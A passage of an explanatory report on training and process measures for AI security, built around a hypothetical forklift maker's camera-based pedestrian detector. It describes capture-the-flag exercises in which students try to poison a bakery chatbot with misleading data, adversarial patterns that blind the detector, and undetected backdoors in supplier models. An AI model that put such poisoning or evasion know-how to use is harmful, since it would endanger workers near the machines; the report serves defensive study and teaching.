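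Nazari and colleagues conclude that both formats achieved significant learning outcomes and that the shorter one had better completion rates. The first run can't support a claim about learning, because it has only two test results and no earlier scores to compare them with. The completion rates were 19 per cent for the longer format and 37 per cent for the shorter. If the format made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance roughly one time in four with so few people. The second group also contained more academics, who may find it easier to attend.

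The practical lessons are more convincing. An independent evaluator who attended the second run reported that some participants could not unzip a file and were unprepared for the laboratory tools. Two of the five who answered the final survey said the exercise instructions needed improvement, and one complained that classmates kept their cameras off and probably weren't there. The forklift maker should check what its staff can already do and hold the course during working hours.

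### Two poisoning exercises

In a capture-the-flag exercise, participants solve a security puzzle to obtain a hidden code, the flag. Kakkad and colleagues built two such exercises about poisoning and tried them on 15 students, allowing 15 minutes per exercise. In the easier one, the students typed in sentences until a text model recognised six product categories with at least 80 per cent confidence. This exercise shows how a model learns from its users but involves no attack. In the harder one, they had to feed a bakery's chatbot misleading data until it misidentified a particular cookie.

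Twelve students solved the easy exercise, but none solved the hard one, so no student completed a poisoning attack. About half still thought 15 minutes had been enough for it.

Kakkad and colleagues asked the students before and afterwards how far they agreed with four statements. Interest in machine learning did not change. Afterwards, more students thought that machine learning and security were connected, and more thought that such exercises could teach machine learning. Slightly fewer were enthusiastic about the exercises as a way to learn security. The study had no knowledge test and no comparison group.

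The students were also an unusually favourable audience. The researchers had advertised for "security or CTF enthusiasts", all but one of the students had done capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises before, and only two had a background in AI. The exercises barely changed their interest, perhaps because it was already high. Data scientists who have never thought about attacks might respond more strongly, though they might not volunteer. None of the 12 professionals in the accompanying survey mentioned using CTF platforms to keep up with attacks on AI. They relied mostly on social media, and some used online courses, blogs or research papers.

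### How developers prefer to learn

For *Software security in practice*, Assal, Morkonda and colleagues (2025) interviewed professional software developers about how they learn security and why they do or don't apply it. The developers preferred to learn it as part of their work. Ryan and colleagues cite observations inside companies suggesting that occasions such as audits, code reviews and reports from scanning tools are suitable for this. At the forklift maker, the data scientist could sit beside the attack tester while the tester develops a new pattern, and learn from a model they already know.

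Assal and colleagues planned to study only knowledge, but added motivation when they noticed that developers with the necessary knowledge might still lack the drive to use it. Knowledge and motivation also influence each other. A motivated developer without knowledge cannot do much, and a developer who feels incapable of securing a product may stop trying. Teaching developers security tasks they can manage may therefore make them more willing to do them. This is some reason to offer training even where incentives are weak, although training does not give developers more time in the project schedule.

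They expect developers who care about security themselves to get better results than those who only follow a rule. This expectation fits how participants described their teams, but it comes from a psychological theory of motivation rather than a comparison of the products those teams built.

### From interest to safer products

Interest in a course, test scores, behaviour at work and the security of the product are separate outcomes. A developer can enjoy a course and pass the test but, facing the same deadlines at work, release the same detector as before. Kakkad and colleagues measured interest and opinions, and Nazari and colleagues measured test scores. Neither study followed participants back to work or tested a model they built there. No study of AI security training seems to have measured whether it produces a more secure AI component.

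There is more research on training for ordinary software security, but still not much. In a systematic review, Ryan and colleagues found no earlier work that mainly examined whether training makes code more secure. Some studies had looked at the question in passing, with confusing results. One laboratory study described security classes and good results as "highly correlated" in its text, but its table gave a correlation of -0.313, meaning that people who had taken classes did slightly worse.

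The best-known evidence comes from Build It, Break It, Fix It, a programming contest in which teams wrote software and then attacked each other's. The original paper described the difference associated with an online security course as quite large, but the p-value was 0.086, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Later papers on the same data reported that the course had no significant effect, and a literature review then suggested that training was not a significant factor in preventing vulnerabilities. Ryan and colleagues rightly object that failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none. But the contest doesn't show that the course worked either, because people who take a security course may already differ from those who don't.

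Companies that sell training report much clearer success. Secure Code Warrior says in *Trust Score Reveals the Value of Secure by Design Upskilling Initiatives* that companies with at least 7,000 developers can expect 47 to 53 per cent fewer vulnerabilities. This claim at least concerns products rather than quiz scores. However, a large company that starts training its developers may buy better scanning tools or hire more reviewers at the same time, and the vendor has an interest in crediting the training.

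Several studies suggest why security knowledge may not lead to secure products. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 20 students had to store passwords, and some who understood the security concepts still produced insecure solutions. *Can Security Become a Routine?* (2017) followed a development group after consultants had tested its product, reported the flaws and given security training. According to Ryan and colleagues, the momentum from this work faded because the organisation's structure did not support it. They contrast this with a company where developers struggled at first to apply their formal training but improved their practice through daily discussions of security.

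Reminding developers to look for security problems may sometimes achieve as much as training them. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues describe an online experiment with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Asking participants to look for a security problem significantly improved their chances of finding a common and easily fixed flaw. Many evidently knew enough to find it but, without the prompt, were looking for something else.

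The findings about workplaces probably apply to AI too, because deadlines and forgotten lessons don't depend on the kind of flaw. The finding about reminders applies only partly. If someone asks the embedded developer to look for security problems, the developer may well notice that the update routine skips a signature check. But finding a detector's blind spot requires attacking the detector, a skill the developers in these studies did not need.

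### Every developer or a few specialists

The case for teaching everyone is that anyone on a project can make an insecure decision. A manager may cancel the second labelling contractor to save money, or a safety engineer may multiply the failure rates of two sensors even though one object can deceive both. Security specialists can't object to decisions they don't see, and there are few of them. Ryan and colleagues note that developers often outnumber security auditors by more than a hundred to one, and most of the 962 developers in their survey had never been offered training in secure coding.

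The case for specialists is that a short course can't produce a practitioner. Someone who has learned to run one attack tool may trust a detector that a better attack would defeat, which could be worse than knowing nothing. Teaching everyone also takes time. If the maker sent 40 engineers through all twelve SecureAI sessions, the training would take 960 working hours, or 24 weeks of one person's time. An attack tester could use those weeks to develop patterns against every new version of the detector.

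In a company the size of the forklift maker, the amount of training should probably depend on the role. Everyone who makes decisions about the detector should spend an hour or two watching it stop detecting a colleague and discussing how their own work relates to the failure. The data scientist and the security engineer need several days of practice on the company's own model. One practitioner, employed or hired for each release, should carry out the final attack tests. This division fits the evidence on relevance and learning in context, but nobody has compared it with a course for all 40 people.

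### A trial of training

The four-group experiment proposed earlier would distinguish a lack of knowledge from a lack of incentive. Testing whether a particular course makes AI components safer requires only two groups of teams, provided both get the same amount of time. One group would spend five days learning to attack and defend a detector, and the other would get five free days to improve its detector however it liked. If the second group got no time, any benefit to the first group might come from the extra time rather than the teaching.

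Every team would work on the same small test vehicle with a camera, a lidar and a brake. Researchers would assign whole companies at random, because colleagues share what they learn. Three months later, an independent team that doesn't know who took the course would develop new attack patterns against each vehicle and record how often it fails to stop for a dummy in 300 runs. The researchers would also count failures without an attack and needless stops, because a vehicle that never moves would otherwise get a perfect score.

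The number of teams matters more than the number of runs. If failure rates vary between teams with a standard deviation $\sigma$, an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average improvement of $\delta$ at the usual threshold requires about

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

teams in each group. Suppose untrained teams' vehicles fail in 40 per cent of attacked runs on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Detecting a drop to 20 per cent would take 16 teams per group, and detecting a drop to 30 per cent would take 64. With one team from each company and five people per team, the smaller trial needs 160 people, far more than any evaluation of AI security training described here. Teams that abandon the course must still submit a vehicle, and the researchers must count them in their original group. If they tested only the teams that finished, they would repeat the main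 weakness of the SecureAI evaluation.

The researchers should test the detector separately from the whole vehicle, because trained teams might make the machine safer by letting the lidar trigger the brake directly, without building a better detector. After a year, every team should retrain its detector on new images, and the researchers should test it against new patterns. A maker whose trucks stay in service for a decade or more would gain little from a benefit that disappears with the next model.

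## Process changes that make scarce expertise go further

Even a good course would leave most of the forklift maker's 40 engineers at novice level. But the maker can organise the work so that people who know little about attacks still make secure decisions.

### Specialists, joint reviews and defaults

The most direct change is to put a security specialist on the team that builds the detector. The specialist sits in planning meetings and reads proposed changes, so the data scientist doesn't have to know which decisions would interest an attacker. The specialist can also object if a manager wants to drop the second labelling contractor. Microsoft's 2005 process gave every product team such an adviser. CISA recommends that plant owners involve the security team and experts on AI, IT and the plant, but it reports no results. The company whose developers improved through daily discussions of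 security is an encouraging example, but it is a single case without a comparison.

A specialist shared by eight teams has five hours a week for each, and meetings may use up most of that. The specialist may also know ordinary security but little about attacks on AI models.

In a joint review, the safety engineer and the security engineer examine each change together, so neither has to master the other's field. If the security engineer wants the onboard computer to shut down when it detects an intruder, for example, the safety engineer will ask what the brake does then. The British defence project reported finding such conflicts this way, though it had no separate team for comparison. Such reviews fail if they happen after the design is fixed, or if nobody has the authority to settle a disagreement.

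With secure defaults, the safe option applies unless someone deliberately changes it. The maker's training script could reject any batch of images whose hash doesn't match the log, and open every imported model in isolation. The isolation would protect the embedded developer from malicious code in a model file, even if the developer didn't know such code existed. Some experimental evidence supports building security into tools. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which security prompts and guidelines reduced developers' use of insecure AI-generated code.

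A developer with a deadline can switch off a default and forget to restore it, so the script should log every exception and require a second person's approval. Defaults also cover only problems with known solutions, and evasion does not have one.

### Documentation with security fields

A model card is a short standard description of a trained model, and a datasheet does the same for a dataset. The original model card has nine sections, none about security. Appel proposed a tenth in 2025, with five headings. Here are those headings, filled in for version 8 of the forklift's detector.

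| Heading | What it covers | Entry for version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Who can reach the model and what they could gain | Anyone in the warehouse can put an object in front of the camera |
| Training and evaluation data | Sources, cleaning, adversarial training | 20,000 warehouse images, two labels for each new one, adversarial training |
| Model security | Measures applied to the model itself, such as inspection | No reliable check of the supplier's model for backdoors |
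| Theft and inference | Limits on queries, logins, secure storage | No limit on queries, because anyone who rents a truck can test its camera |
| Security testing | Tests and their results | First candidate hit the dummy in 2 of 300 runs, second in none |

Appel also adds four questions to the datasheet: whether the dataset's purpose makes attacks more likely, what protection the creators applied while processing the data, which successful attacks on the dataset are known, and whether it will get security updates.

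With such a template, the data scientist doesn't have to guess which facts the security engineer will need, but it only helps if people fill it in. Appel cites a study of existing model cards in which fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20 per cent of the cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations. A longer card may well be left incomplete even more often. Appel also warns that the person filling in the card may lack the necessary information and enter something false, and that a public card could help attackers. The forklift maker could keep the full card internal and give customers a summary.

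Appel has not tested whether the template makes models more secure, but suggests how to find out. A company would require some of its staff, but not others, to use it, and researchers would then attack both groups' systems and compare how often the attacks succeeded. The company should choose the staff at random, because managers might otherwise pick their most careful people.

### A bill of materials for the detector

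CISA says a bill of materials for AI software needs the same minimum contents as one for any other software, and a G7 paper discusses additional contents. CISA also wants vendors to state where the models in their products are hosted. Part of the list for version 8 might look like this, with invented entries and shortened hashes.

| Part | Version or amount | Origin | Hash | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
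| Detector | 8 | Forklift maker | 4c91… | Patterns that nobody has tried |
| Pre-trained model | 3.2 | Camera supplier | a07e… | Which public image collections the supplier used |
| Older images | 12,000 | Customers' warehouses | b5d2… | Who labelled the earliest ones |
| New images | 8,000 in 20 batches | Customers' warehouses, two labelling contractors | One for each batch | Whether anyone staged a scene for the camera |
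| Library that runs the model | 2.14 | Open-source project | e83f… | Flaws not yet discovered |

If researchers announce a flaw in version 2.14 of the library, anyone at the maker can search the list and find the affected trucks in minutes. Without the list, the maker would need someone who remembers how each version was made. If the announcement is about a public image collection instead, the last column shows that the maker has to call the supplier.

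A hash proves that a file is the one on the list, but not that the file is harmless. The list also becomes misleading if nobody updates it when the model is retrained, so the training script should write it automatically.

### Contracts and reports from outside

The maker can fill some of the gaps in the list by requiring disclosure in its contracts. A contract could require the supplier to name its training datasets before the sale and to report any backdoor within five working days of learning about it. The maker then doesn't need an expert who can work out the model's history from the file. CISA suggests that plant owners go further and set a policy on how the vendor may use the plant's data, including where the vendor stores the data and how it encrypts them. It also suggests asking whether the product can work without constant access to the vendor's cloud.

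CISA doesn't say how often vendors agree to such terms. A small forklift maker has little bargaining power with a large camera company. If the camera company breaks its promise, the forklift maker can claim damages but still has an unsafe detector.

Outsiders will also find weaknesses that the maker's own team missed. To report them, they need a public address, and the maker needs someone who can reproduce the failure. For a detector, a useful report contains the model version, a file of the pattern that caused the failure, the distance and lighting, the number of attempts, and the result with a plain grey patch of the same size. A form with these fields lets a warehouse manager send usable evidence without knowing what evasion is. The channel fails if the person reading the reports looks only for programming errors and closes the case because the software worked as written. It can also fail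 if too many reports arrive.

### How a shared resource hub came first

Each maker could write its own templates and scripts, but it would be cheaper to share them. A resource hub for this purpose came first for cost-effectiveness in a field-wide agenda of July 2026. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, collected 68 possible projects through interviews and a workshop. The workshop's 14 experts scored each project's importance from 1 to 5, seven other experts scored the effort it would take, and researchers counted existing efforts with the same aim. They then calculated

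$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}.$$

The hub ranked first, with a cost-effectiveness score of 2.29, because it is cheap and few others are building one. Its importance score of 8.75 was the lowest among the 20 projects with published scores. The most important project, a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, scored 46.89 for importance but only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which is about 4 for the hub and about 260 for the strategy.

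An importance of 8.75 is possible on a scale of 1 to 5 because Gekker and colleagues converted the scores to -10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. A single 5 therefore counts as much as ten 4s. The published average and standard deviation for the hub fit only one set of whole-number scores, from 12 experts who gave one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. If the expert who gave the 5 had given a 4, the average would have been

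$$\frac{2 \times 10 + 5 \times 1 + 4 \times 0 - 10}{12} = 1.25,$$

and the hub's cost-effectiveness would have been about 0.33, too low for the top ten. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small and that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings. In this case it decided the winner.

The hub may be a good idea anyway, because it takes little to try. Gekker and colleagues want one or a few curators to start with a small collection and note what each tool is good for, when someone last reviewed it and whether it is out of date. A "Start here" page would give developers basic checks and safe patterns without their having to become security experts. But the agenda focuses on the most capable general-purpose AI, so a hub built to its plan might contain little about cameras on forklifts.

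The second item on the published list is specifications for rigorous attack testing. These would address cases where two makers each report 300 successful runs, but against very different attackers. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells such testing. They disclose this, and RAND, the research organisation behind the agenda, had independent reviewers check for bias.

### Whether AI can supply the missing expertise

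A manufacturer without security specialists might use an AI model instead. In a university course project, Radaideh and Khreis (2026, *SMSI*) automated much of a conventional threat analysis. Their program reads a model of a system's architecture and looks up each component's known flaws in a public database. It then predicts which attack techniques each flaw makes possible and suggests countermeasures from a NIST catalogue. An analyst can trace every suggestion back to the component that prompted it.

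They tried it on an invented hospital gateway that connects bedside devices to a cloud service. The gateway has nine software components with 199 known flaws. The prediction of attack techniques was the hardest step, and they tested it on separate collections of flaws for which the right answers were known:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A language model's first guess was a right technique | 51.8 per cent of 419 flaws |
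| At least one of its first five guesses was right | 78.3 per cent of the same flaws |
| Share of all right techniques among those five guesses | 35.4 per cent |
| Trained classifier, all predictions pooled | 0.757 out of 1 |
| Trained classifier, every technique weighted equally | 0.383 out of 1 |
| A right countermeasure was among the first ten suggestions | 79.8 per cent of 94 techniques |

The classifier's two scores differ so much because it did well on common techniques and failed completely on at least ten rare ones. A novice who relied on it would get a convincing analysis that left out the unusual attacks.

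Radaideh and Khreis write that the program replaces days of expert work, but they did not test it with analysts and want an analyst to review its output. None of the nine components was a trained model. Like the attack-tree tool SAFT-GT, the program starts from published software flaws, so it would also miss the patterned jacket. They used a small language model that runs on a local computer. The strongest current models would probably identify the jacket straight away if asked how to attack a camera-based brake.

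But someone has to ask the AI assistant about security. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched 14 of them complete a programming task with an assistant. The task descriptions didn't mention security. None of the 14 mentioned it in their first instruction to the assistant (elsewhere the paper gives the figure as 12 of 14), although several had just described security concerns in the interview. Only two caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that the new code let any user change anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it listed attacks that the engineer hadn't thought of.

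Bappy and colleagues conclude that these assistants lead developers to consider security more when reviewing code and less when writing it, and that they amplify the knowledge a developer already has. The sessions alone can't establish this shift, because nobody did the tasks without AI. One participant also said he would not have accepted the same result in his real job. The forklift maker can still easily add the second engineer's question to the standard instructions for its coding assistant. Bappy and colleagues recommend shared instructions of this kind and automatic security checks of generated code.

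### When finding flaws outruns fixing them

If AI makes weaknesses easy to find, someone still has to check and fix them. Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic launched in April 2026, uses the company's models to find flaws in widely used software. By May, Anthropic was calling it a major challenge that flaws are easier to find than to fix, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

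The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws in November. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger had 217 flaws marked as fixed, 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, and 193 not yet reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 per cent of the reported flaws were therefore marked as fixed. In the eight weeks before the ledger's latest update, Anthropic's total findings rose by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed rose by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

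VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its count is the least favourable one. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own dashboard lists 5,087 reported flaws and that maintainers have released fixes for 629 of them, which is still only one in eight. That share may rise, because Anthropic calls patches a lagging indicator that takes a long time to create, and almost two thirds of the ledger's entries had appeared since early September.

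Maintainers disagree about the quality of the reports. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were of low severity, and he had not yet decided on the rest. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), a representative of OpenSSL, an encryption library, calls the reports as good as those from people and sometimes better, especially when they include a working attack. Security staff seem fairly content with AI tools overall. Kholoosi, Le and Babar surveyed 60 practitioners for *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of those who used such tools to manage vulnerabilities, 69 per cent were satisfied, though false alarms and missing context were common complaints.

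The forklift maker would have more trouble keeping up than curl's maintainers, because it can't correct a detector with a few lines of code. If an AI finds ten new patterns a week, 40 more will accumulate during the maker's four-week targeted test of a retrained model. One retraining can deal with many similar patterns, and a lidar monitor protects against many that nobody has found yet. The maker should therefore have the AI group its findings and test them against the whole truck before an engineer looks at them.

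### Whether checklists only produce paperwork

One objection to templates, bills of materials and review forms is that people will fill them in to satisfy an auditor without changing the product. The risk sections of existing model cards are mostly empty, which supports this objection. Gekker and colleagues favour standards but also warn against rigid checklists that become obsolete as attacks change. A form that took an hour for every model would use up time the specialist could have spent attacking a model.

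A reminder can make people use knowledge they already have, as it did in the experiment by Braz and colleagues. A checklist can give everyone that reminder every time, but it won't help with an attack that neither its author nor its user has heard of.

Form fields are more useful when they require evidence of the work. A team can answer yes to "Has the team tested the model against attack?" without running a test. If the field instead requires the pattern files, the number of weeks the testers had and the number of failures in 300 runs, the team has to do the test first, and another engineer can repeat it. The maker can also check whether people use the forms. Twice a year, the security engineer could put a wrong hash into the bill of materials of a test release. If the release goes through, people aren't using the bill of materials to check releases.
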